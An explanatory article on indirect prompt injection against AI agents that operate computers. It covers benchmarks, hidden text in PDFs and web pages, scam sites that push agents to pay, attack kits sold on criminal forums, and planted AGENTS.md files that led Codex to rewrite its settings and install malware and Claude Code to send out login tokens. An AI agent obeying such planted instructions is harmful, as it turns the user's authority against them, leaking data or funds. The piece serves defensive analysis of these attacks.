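# Security risks when malicious content in files or web pages takes over an AI agent with computer access

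## Agents that operate a computer, and why outside content can steer them

A computer-using agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by reading a computer's screen or files and then clicking, typing or running commands. People use such agents to fill in forms, test software, write programs and work through email. During these tasks, an agent often reads content that its user did not write, such as web pages, attachments and shared documents. Anyone who can put instructions into that content may be able to change what the agent does next. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, and the attacker's instruction is the injected instruction.

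Computer use became available to developers as a product in October 2024, when Anthropic released a Claude model that could operate a desktop. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted the model's ability to return the coordinates of a point in a screenshot, which let it specify where to click. Earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not do this. Willison also quoted Anthropic's advice to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions because of prompt injection. Two years later, Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, repeats that advice almost word for word, even though Anthropic has since trained its models to resist the attack and added automatic screening of what they read.

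### From request to action

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to summarise a proposal that a supplier has emailed as a PDF, and to save the summary in the team's shared folder. The model connects to the manager's computer only through an ordinary program that the agent's developer writes.

In the exchange that Anthropic documents, the program first sends the model the manager's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls, such as taking a screenshot or clicking at a certain point. The program carries out these calls in order on the host (the real or virtual computer on which the agent acts) and returns the results, which may be a screenshot, the output of a command or a short confirmation. The model reads the results and replies with further calls. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats without input from the manager until the model replies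 without a tool call or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) divide the same loop a little more finely, into perception, context integration, reasoning, action and feedback. Context integration matters most for security because it is the stage where the agent merges what it has just observed with the user's instructions, its memory and the task history. The text of the supplier's proposal therefore enters the model's input when the agent opens the file, and it is normally still there when the model chooses whether to write the summary, open a second file or send an email.

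A single round can include many actions. Claude can return a batch of them in one reply, and since one batch may complete a whole multistep operation, Anthropic warns developers who want a person to confirm consequential steps to check before each action. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that developers let the model write short scripts for the program to run, so that one call can combine many actions with loops and conditions. Both arrangements save time but leave fewer natural pauses in which the manager might look at what the agent is doing.

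### Powers and permissions

Anthropic's toolset has 17 tools for viewing a screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard, and Claude typically uses them alongside a command line and a text editor. Other agents have wider powers. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines five widely used agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. All five could, at least in part, read and write files, start other programs, fetch material from the network and keep notes between sessions. Many agents can also reach connected services, meaning outside accounts or systems such as email, cloud storage, a code repository or a bank.

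An operating system usually gives a program, including an AI agent, the permissions of the user who started it. The agent therefore ordinarily has the user's powers but not those of the operating system itself. Li and colleagues write that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether the output follows from the user's request or from something in a file. They looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and judged 65 to be missing, most of them protections such as separate levels of privilege and tamper-proof logs. The count depends on their own classification. They also acknowledge that the agent as a whole is restricted by approval prompts and by sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Within those limits, though, the agent can act on anything it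 has read with the same authority.

Jones and colleagues describe a typical agent on the web as working in a session where the user has already signed in, without logging in again between tasks. The website cannot reliably distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's.

Developers can reduce this exposure. Anthropic's reference setup runs in a container, a sealed-off software environment on the host computer, and OpenAI advises developers to use a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop and to keep passwords out of the agent's view. But an agent asked to save a summary in a team's folder needs access to that folder. Once the agent has signed in to a connected service, isolating the host does little to limit what the agent can do in that service, and Anthropic warns that applications requiring a login raise the risk of a bad outcome from prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic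 AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine the level of risk the agent can introduce.

### One stream of text

Once the agent has opened the proposal, the model's input contains material from several authors who should have very different degrees of influence.

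| Part of the input | Who wrote it | What influence it ought to have |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | The developer of the agent | Limits what the agent may do in any task |
| The request | The purchasing manager | Sets the task |
| Screenshots and command output | The host's software, along with whoever wrote the content on display | Shows the agent where it has got to |
| The proposal | The supplier, or anyone who altered the file on its way | Supplies facts for the summary |

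Nothing in the input itself enforces the right-hand column. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current agents generally combine trusted instructions and other material "into a unified input". Developers mark the parts with labels and separators and train models to give the labels weight, but the labels are themselves text that the model has to weigh. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says such markings are useful engineering practice but not "a hard security boundary".

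The model cannot disregard every instruction that appears in a document, because ordinary work depends on some of them. The proposal may ask for questions by a certain date, and a good summary should mention the date. The manager may next ask the agent to register the firm with the supplier by following the steps on page three. An outsider wrote those steps, but the agent should follow them for that purpose, and only that purpose, because the manager asked it to. To tell the two situations apart, the model has to judge what the manager meant, and it has to do so again at each turn of the loop.

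Models can often tell their sources apart, though Li and colleagues write that they cannot do so at all. Because models do this unreliably, researchers measure their resistance as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker was allowed. Many evaluations try each attack only once, and CAISI argues that repeated attempts may give a more realistic estimate. When CAISI tested a Claude model from October 2024 on five malicious tasks, it succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% when it tried each attack 25 times. The same attack can fail and then work because a model's output varies from run to run. Some failures may also have come from an agent that accepted the injected instruction but carried it out badly, so the rate is a better measure of harm achieved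 than of how often the model misjudged its sources. The model is now two years old and its figures are out of date, but repetition affects success rates against other models too.

### Indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks and malware

The term prompt injection dates from 2022, and a prompt is the text a language model receives. Until 2023, researchers generally assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*. Companies had begun to connect language models to search engines, email and documents, and the paper's central observation was that this let an outsider reach a model without using it, by leaving text where the model was likely to retrieve it. Greshake and colleagues named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion systems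 and on test applications they had built around GPT-4. CAISI calls the attack "agent hijacking" when it targets an agent and results in a harmful action.

Indirect prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, although the techniques can overlap. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and deliberately tries to get a model to break its developer's rules, usually to obtain material it would otherwise refuse to produce. The user is the victim in indirect prompt injection, and has typically made a legitimate request. If the supplier's PDF contains an injected instruction and the agent responds by sending a rival firm's quotation to an outside address, rules about what users may ask for would not have helped, because the manager asked for nothing unusual.

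Ordinary malware needs a program to run on the victim's machine. The supplier's PDF can do harm with text alone. The text is inert in a normal document viewer, but an agent can act on it using its own legitimate tools. Greshake and colleagues said that prompts themselves could now act as malware, with the language model as the computer that executes them. They also observed that an attacker might not have to spell out each step, since a capable model can work out how to reach a stated goal. Attackers can also combine the two methods by getting an agent with a command line to download and run a conventional malicious program, as early demonstrations in 2024 showed.

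### The confused deputy

The computer security term for this kind of misuse, "confused deputy", long predates language models. It describes a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy told the "nearly true" story behind the term in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

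Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The company had given the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own home directory so that it could record statistics about its use. The company's billing records were also stored there. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

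In Hardy's case, no single part had malfunctioned. The compiler wrote its output where the customer asked, as designed, and the operating system applied its rules correctly. The problem was that the compiler had two sources of authority, the company and the customer, and "no way to keep them apart", so it used the company's permission to carry out the customer's request.

A computer-using agent is in a similar position when it handles the supplier's proposal. The manager is allowed to open the team's folder, send email from the firm's address and perhaps approve a purchase, while the supplier is allowed to do none of these. The manager intentionally gives the agent this authority when starting the task, because the agent needs it to do the work. Once the agent opens the proposal, the supplier's text becomes part of the input from which the model chooses its next action. If an injected instruction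 in that text changes the choice, the agent uses the manager's authority to do what the supplier wants. The email server, like the operating system at Tymshare, carries out the request because it is permitted.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a similar but hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. A malicious actor compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses that access to exploit the agent's privileges, altering contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

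Hardy's remedy was to have the customer give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would use the company's token for its statistics and the customer's token for the debugging output, so a customer with no token for the billing file could not direct output into it. This works because the compiler's code fixes which token goes with which job. A language model has no such fixed assignment. Its whole input shapes each action, and nobody can tell afterwards with any certainty whose words produced it.

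### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language most business software uses to query a database. A carelessly written website might build a query by pasting whatever a visitor typed in a search box into a SQL command. If the visitor typed valid SQL, the database would treat it as part of the command, and the visitor might read or change records that the site's owner never meant to expose. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer first sends the database the command with a gap in it, which fixes the command's structure, and then sends the visitor's text to fill the gap. The database treats that text as a value to look up or store, whatever it contains.

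*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills into the part of memory that controls a program. In cross-site scripting, a visitor's text becomes active code on a web page. In each of the older attacks, one channel carried both commands and data. Engineers contained them by changing the structure of the system, which worked much better than trying to recognise malicious input. The paper's entry for prompt injection under "what fixed it" is "open".

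On this account, the obstacle is that English has no formal grammar like SQL's, which lets a database distinguish commands from values before it processes the visitor's text. "Please send the revised figures to the finance team" is an instruction if the manager types it, but a fact to report if it appears in the supplier's letter. Narisetty and colleagues also cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither careful prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data in current models.

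In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. David C had noticed that colleagues with web security experience tended to assume the problems were alike. People who believe this will expect prompt injection to have a fix equivalent to the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from instructions in SQL. But a language model predicts a continuation of all the text so far, and developers try to add the distinction between instruction and data on top. In the model itself, David C writes, there is "only ever 'next token'", where a token is a word or part of one. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says that organisations can reduce the risk but not remove it. A system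 that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C adds, may be a poor use for a language model.

David C and Narisetty and colleagues disagree less than it seems. Both trace the attack to the same mixing of commands and data, and both conclude that the model cannot reliably separate the two itself. David C's warning is about what people infer from the similarity to SQL injection. The history of SQL injection gives that warning some support. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described. By then SQL was a core part of many websites, and few had protected themselves even though a complete fix was available.

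Whether a future model could have a firm boundary is a harder matter. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that models of the present design cannot. Such a model converts every token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for the manager's words and the supplier's. Suppose an ideal observer sees only the model's internal numbers and must guess whether they came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

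½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of numbers differ in their distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If TV is 0, the observer can only toss a coin. Unless TV is exactly 1, some error remains.

The proof by Pant and colleagues supports less than they claim. The overlap is certain for single tokens, since "the" gets the same numbers whoever typed it. But a model chooses its actions from later representations that also reflect position and surrounding text, and for those Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. A non-zero error may also be small. A TV of 0.98 would leave an error of 1%, although an average that low gives little protection when an attacker can choose text that falls in the overlap. A more serious problem is that the theorem's central security property requires only that decisions about tools and permissions stay the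 same when untrusted text changes form but keeps its meaning. A model that followed every injected instruction, however phrased, would satisfy it. The result is best read as a reason to doubt guarantees that rest on the model alone. The measurements that Narisetty and colleagues cite, and the developers' own warnings, are stronger evidence that today's models lack the boundary. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that Claude sometimes follows commands found in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

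Pant and colleagues also say that their theorem does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts with a restricted connection between them, or systems in which something other than the model decides whether an action may go ahead. The agent loop already has a place for such a check, because an ordinary program carries out every tool call. In the purchasing manager's case, that program could hold all outgoing email until the manager approved it, whatever the model had read in the proposal. Several designs that separate instructions from data also place checks there.

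## Malicious text in documents and web pages

The purchasing manager could read the supplier's proposal before handing it to an agent, but might still miss malicious text, because the agent may receive text that the manager's screen does not show.

### Displayed text and extracted text

A PDF contains directions for drawing each page, and it can also contain text for software to extract. This text lets people search a document or copy a passage, and it lets assistive software read the page to someone who cannot see it. But nothing guarantees that it matches the displayed page, as Howard (2026) explains in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*.

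Web pages can also show a person something different from what an agent reads. A browser applies a page's styling, which can hide text from a person. Many agents instead pass the page's code through an extractor, a program that keeps the words and ignores the styling. Saxton (2026) tested this in *Hidden prompts in web content* with a fake council page about bin collections. The visible text said the service cost £52 a year. Saxton also planted six instructions for AI readers, most of them invisible to a person, such as to run a command, email configuration files to an outside address or report that the service was free. The extractor dropped two of the instructions and passed on the other four as ordinary page text, so the model's input included both the £52 price and a statement that there was no charge.

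Extracting text can also remove the evidence that a passage was never meant for display. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 injected instructions from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in several formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's code. Part of that difference arose because the code was often too long for the model, and a fifth of those runs ended in an error. However, a condensed format that preserved the page's structure also produced a rate of 1.1%, with few errors, so the structural clues seem to help models resist injected instructions.

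An agent that works from screenshots sees roughly what a person would see, so it misses most text that is hidden from people. But it takes in everything on the screen, including advertisements, chat messages and emails from strangers. A person watching the same screen would probably notice a suspicious message, but people usually delegate a task so that they do not have to watch.

### An algebra quiz with a sixth problem

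Howard tested whether text invisible to human readers would change an assistant's work, using two PDF versions of a school algebra quiz. The versions looked the same on the page, with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second also contained text that appeared only when software extracted it. Some of it was addressed to an AI solver, with instructions to identify its provider and version, deal with a cryptographic signature and follow an instruction borrowed from the film *The Shining*. The hidden text also included a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation.

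Howard gave each version of the quiz to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a fresh session with the same neutral request for a complete worked answer sheet. Both agents solved the five problems and the challenge in each version. With the altered quiz, they also solved the sixth problem correctly.

Both assistants disclosed the discrepancy in their answer sheets. Claude wrote that the extra problem was in the PDF's text but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes aimed at an AI as content and not as instructions, but its sheet also included the sixth answer. Neither assistant reproduced the phrase from the film, complied with the signing request, or visibly answered the question about its identity.

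The assistants therefore rejected the additions that read like orders to an AI and accepted the one that read like part of the job. The user had authorised an answer sheet for the quiz. Whoever wrote the unseen text had no authority to make the quiz longer, but both assistants treated the added problem as part of the task. Such an addition is harder to guard against than an instruction to abandon the task for another, because an algebra problem in an algebra quiz gives a model little reason for suspicion.

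What they did seems defensible for an answer sheet. The user had asked for a complete sheet, the file did contain six problems, and a user who read the note could strike out the extra answer. The defence would be much weaker for an agent that sends emails or places orders, because the action might be over before anyone read the note.

Howard ran each assistant once on each version, for a total of four answer sheets. These are enough to show that the behaviour can happen, but not to estimate a failure rate or predict what the same assistant would do on a second try. Howard also had no control over how each product processed the PDF, so it is unclear from the sheets at which step the extra problem became part of the assignment. The extra problem was harmless, and nothing in the test suggests that either assistant would have accepted a damaging one as readily. Their handling of the signing request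 is slight evidence that they would not have.

### Injected instructions in plain view

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studies how agents respond to injected instructions visible on the screen. It has 306 test cases and uses working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, a user gives the agent a harmless task, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, and leaves it unsupervised. The attacker controls only what an ordinary seller, advertiser or correspondent could, and has not broken into the website. The injected instruction appears in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites, in a chat message on Messenger, and in an email.

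About 72% of the cases required access to the host, such as its files or command line, and the rest could take place entirely in a browser. More than half aimed both to cause an unauthorised action and to exfiltrate data. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each attack had succeeded, based on the record of the run. Their verdicts matched human judgements 95% of the time.

The computer-using agents ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Anthropic's computer-use software. Cao and colleagues also tested six models in agents that could operate only a web browser: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. The table gives attack success rates with one attempt per case, averaged over three runs of the benchmark.

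| Imitated platform | Computer-using agent, Sonnet 3.5 | Computer-using agent, Sonnet 3.7 | Browser-only agents, lowest and highest of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4.4% | 31.7% | 73.7% to 100% |
| Booking.com | 12.2% | 36.7% | 75.4% to 98.3% |
| BBC News | 0% | 16.7% | 49.1% to 96.5% |
| Messenger | 51.3% | 46.2% | 16.7% to 76.7% |
| Email | 44.9% | 37.2% | 30.0% to 50.0% |

The headline figures from this work, 51% for computer-using agents and 100% for browser-only ones, each come from one model on one platform. The 51% is also based on few cases, because Messenger accounts for only about 23 of the 306 and the two types of agent split those.

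Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-using agents' lower attack success rates to Anthropic's training against prompt injection and an extra protection in its software. Sonnet 3.7 appears in both groups, which allows a partial check. On the imitation of Amazon, attacks succeeded 32% of the time against the computer-using version and every time against the browser-only version. But the two versions did about equally badly on email, and the computer-using version did worse on Messenger, where attacks succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the browser-only version. The groups also faced different test cases, because some attacks needed access to the host. Anthropic's protections may well have helped against the pop-ups, but the comparison does not show how much.

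The user's request strongly affected how often Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task. It did so in 97% of cases when Cao and colleagues asked it to reply to harmless emails, but in only 17% when they asked it to summarise the emails. The 57% reported for Gemini's attempts on email in the main results is the average of the two, so it describes neither job well. Cao and colleagues conclude that an agent is more likely to adopt an injected instruction that resembles the work it is already doing. Howard's quiz is consistent with this, though it was very small.

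All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so their rates may not match those of current products. VPI-Bench is better evidence that an agent can complete such an attack than of how often one would do so today. RedTeamCUA, a related benchmark, covers damage to the host in more detail.

### How common planted text is on the web

In Howard's quiz and in VPI-Bench, the researchers planted the malicious text themselves. Evidence from the live web may show planted text, an attempt that reached a working agent, or confirmed harm, and news reports often fail to distinguish between the three. Planted text is the easiest to find because anyone can search public pages for it. Evidence of the other two is mostly in the records of the people and companies that run agents.

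The most systematic count of prompt injections on the web is by Khodayari and colleagues (April 2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many were false positives, since tutorials and news stories about the attack use the same phrases. Manual review left 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 sites, or roughly eight pages per million.

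Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 instances through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The team searched specifically for injected text, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common it is, but they bring the total available for studying its purposes to 15,387.

| Aim of the planted text | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI's output | 8,894 |
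| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtain confidential data | 13 |

Some instances have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Nearly all of those in the top row are meant to make the AI produce nonsense, though 157 are meant to make it issue commands, some destructive. Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft were aimed only at the developer's standing rules for the model.

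In the Common Crawl sample, website operators wrote 81% of the injected instructions, often to keep out or confuse the automated programs that collect text for AI companies. Much of this text is therefore not criminal in the ordinary sense. Another 18% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements, and fewer than 2% came from visitors leaving comments. Much of the text is copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all instances. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, two-thirds already contained an injected instruction then.

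In the summarising test, models followed the injected instruction in only 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%) across all formats, with one run for each combination of instruction, format and model. Closed models followed it in 5 of 800 runs. The test covered a single, simple task, and the models had no tools. Khodayari and colleagues caution that they did not test whether the influence would carry over into an agent's later actions. They also found six runs in which the model identified the injected instruction as an attack but still complied.

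The count is a lower bound because the search could find only familiar wording, mainly in English, and could not read text inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login, and a site can show an AI agent something different from what it shows the archive's crawler. An attacker targeting one company's agent could email the text and would have little reason to post it on a public page. The small number of data-theft attempts is therefore good evidence about the open web but not about inboxes and shared folders.

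Google scanned several editions of the same archive and in April 2026 reported a similar mixture of pranks, promotion, efforts to deter AI readers, and a few attempts at theft or destruction that looked like experiments by individual site owners. It found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the number of detections, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

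### Live sites built to take money

A July 2026 report from the security company Zscaler, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two criminal campaigns. In one, the attacker set up a site that resembled the documentation for a Python software library and got it to rank highly in searches. An agent looking for help with a programming error would read that it had to buy a licence key for about $3, by card or in cryptocurrency. The key was fake. Human visitors saw the same demand, so the site targeted people as well as agents. Zscaler traced it to an account with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar site. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to persuade AI systems that the imitation was the official site.

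Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it tools for browsing and payment, and tested it on the first site with 26 models. Zscaler set no spending limit and used no real money. Four models made the payment: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For the DeBank imitation, Zscaler asked the models which addresses they trusted. None chose the fake when they could compare it with the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it tested each model, so a model that passed might fail on another try.

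In its report, Zscaler calls these results evidence of "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but the agent that paid was Zscaler's own, running in a sandbox. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the wallet in earlier schemes. There could still be victims, because card payments would not show up in the wallet. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. Losses that small could easily go unreported. However, neither Zscaler nor SC Media identifies any agent that paid outside of testing.

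*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states in its summary that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. The database labels that summary as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report does not support the claim. Anyone who counts entries in such databases to estimate how often agents cause losses should check the evidence for each one.

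### Tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell tools for these attacks. In July 2026, *Notes from Underground*, a report by the email security company Proofpoint, described advertisements in closed criminal forums for tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injected instructions. The advertised subscriptions started at about $150 a month. One sample PDF looked like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but was meant to make an agent send its owner's spreadsheets to the attacker. When Proofpoint's researchers looked it up on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, none of the products flagged it, because the file contained no malicious program.

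The calendar invitations could reach an agent with even less action by the victim. In Proofpoint's example, the email program automatically added the meeting to the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it. An assistant asked to summarise the week's appointments might then read the attacker's text even though the victim had not opened anything.

An advertisement is evidence that the seller expects to find buyers, but it does not establish that the product works. Proofpoint describes the techniques as experimental and doubts, for instance, that an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs as the seller intended. Reports in the following months added little. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), an article published in August and updated in November, relies on Proofpoint's findings and notes that they do not establish widespread exploitation.

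Proofpoint cited one earlier case from the live web, which security researchers at Unit 42 had described in March in *Fooling AI Agents*. A scam page contained text meant to make an automated ad reviewer approve it. Such cases are still few. Proofpoint suggests, speculatively but plausibly, that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. It expects more of them to target AI systems as companies use more of these systems.

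## Instruction files and tool responses that agents follow by design

The supplier's proposal had no authority over the purchasing manager's agent, but developers build agents to follow certain other text. Suppose the manager's team keeps a short file in the shared folder with instructions for any agent that works there to give prices in euros and name summaries after the supplier. An agent that follows these instructions is working properly. If an outsider changes the file, the agent may well follow the outsider's instructions too, because it is built to follow the file.

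The weak point is then that an outsider can write to a place the agent trusts. A model that is good at spotting suspicious text will still help, but less than it would with a PDF, because the agent expects to find instructions in the trusted place.

| Text the agent reads | Who normally writes it | What influence it ought to have |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary document or web page | Anyone | Supplies facts for the task |
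| Instruction file | The owner of the folder or project | Sets standing rules for work in that folder |
| Guidance file on a website | The website's operator | Explains how to find and use what the site offers |
| Reply from a tool | The company that runs the tool | Reports the result of a call, or how to correct a failed one |

### Instruction files

The best-known instruction file is AGENTS.md, a plain-text file that programmers place in a project's folder. It might list the tools the project uses and explain how to run its tests, so the programmer doesn't have to repeat this in every request. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Codex, Cursor and other coding agents share the format. Anthropic's Claude Code has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md.

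According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, agents trust AGENTS.md files by design, just as they trust a project's other configuration files. Prompt Security, a security company, points out that the AGENTS.md specification has no security model, no boundary between documentation and privileged instructions, and no advice for agents that encounter a file from an untrusted source. Each developer therefore has to decide when an agent should obey a file.

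The decision is hardest with projects that strangers wrote. Programmers copy such projects all the time, instruction files included. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, July 2026) reports that Codex, in a mode meant for unattended use, carried out an attacker's instructions from such a file before it turned to the user's request. Anyone able to get a change into a public project could be the attacker. Tenable, another security company, warns that attackers who tamper with software packages now also target agents' configuration files, partly because reviewers tend to concentrate on what a project's code does.

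In May 2026, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) reported in *Beyond source code* a steady increase since the start of the year in risky or malicious "Skill" files submitted to VirusTotal, which Google owns. A Skill file teaches an agent how to do a particular kind of task. One contained instructions to steal API keys, the codes that let software use a paid service, and had been active for nearly two months without any antivirus product flagging it. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra caution that not every sample was necessarily harmful. The increase is also hard to interpret without a count, because ordinary Skill files became more common over the same months.

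### The Downloads-folder case

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, describes a case that came to light in October 2026. A coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install a malicious package (a bundle of ready-made code) from npm, a public library for JavaScript programmers. The company's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. Weizman and Samet traced the agent's decision to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder that looked like ordinary engineering notes. The agent had started work in that folder, read the file and begun to follow it.

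Weizman and Samet point out that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything, and can choose the file's name and contents. An operating system will not run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but it requires no approval for a text file, even one containing instructions that an agent will follow.

Forever Security built a web page to demonstrate this route, and journalists at BleepingComputer tried it. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Chrome, Edge and Firefox displayed a download notice but saved the file without asking, while Brave asked for approval first. The demonstration shows that a website can plant such a file, but not that one did so on the customer's machine, because a file saved by hand would have ended up in the same place.

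The attack Forever Security reported was new only in its use of the Downloads folder. Forever Security presents it as previously undocumented, but NVIDIA had reported a planted instruction file to OpenAI in July 2025, and Waizman's post was already three months old. In those earlier reports, the attacker had to get into a software project or one of its components, whereas any website the user visits can save a file to Downloads.

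### What the planted file could have done

Weizman and Samet ran the attacker's file in an isolated virtual machine to see what would have happened without the block. Codex altered its own settings and installed the package, which let the attacker's code run on the machine. The settings apply to the whole computer, so the change would also have affected later Codex sessions in other folders.

The company reports that the malware ran in more than 90% of attempts. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, adds that most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and that the team ran the real package only once. The substitution matters little for judging whether Codex would obey the file, but more for judging what the customer stood to lose. According to David, the criminal campaign behind the package delivers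 malware to Windows computers, yet the planted file relied on a component of Apple's macOS. It is therefore unclear how much damage the package would have done on that machine.

Weizman and Samet wrote the file used to test Claude Code, taking inspiration from the attacker's. In about half of attempts, Claude Code sent the user's login token, which keeps the user signed in, to a server that an attacker could control. Anyone who holds the token may be able to use the account. The researchers found Claude much harder to fool than Codex, but the two percentages are a poor basis for comparing the products, because the Codex test used the attacker's own file, which had a different aim.

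Forever Security also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and that in about a quarter of agent sessions the agent opens a real browser, where it might visit a hostile page with nobody watching. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people start agents in Downloads to tidy the folder or work on a new file, which is plausible. But the company sells monitoring for AI agents, and Cornelißen notes that its article is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked the numbers. The customers are also companies, so a firm with thousands of employees may be counted in that half because one of them runs an agent there.

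The article's executive summary claims more than these figures support. It says that every employee who uses both a coding agent and a browser is exposed, and that the attack works without anyone making a mistake. The attack requires the browser to save the file, the user to start an agent in Downloads, the agent to treat the folder as trusted, and the model to comply. All four steps are plausible, and the last three had happened with the customer's agent. An employee who starts the agent only in project folders would not encounter the file.

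### Whether developers can patch it

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is doing what its developer intended, much as a browser is working correctly when it displays a phishing page. They say the problem arises because websites can write to the folder and the agent trusts the files in it as if the user had put them there.

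This describes the fault well, but developers can still add protections. Browsers display phishing pages, but their makers have added warnings about known ones. Operating systems used to run downloaded programs more freely, and Weizman and Samet themselves credit the approval step with ending that danger. An agent could likewise ask the user before obeying an instruction file that came from the web, or ignore such files in Downloads.

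Codex already has a check of this type. Markovic reports that it follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and that Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there. Trust applies to the whole folder, so the user's earlier decision also covers a file that arrives a month later. This is a reasonable shortcut for a project folder that only the user's team can change.

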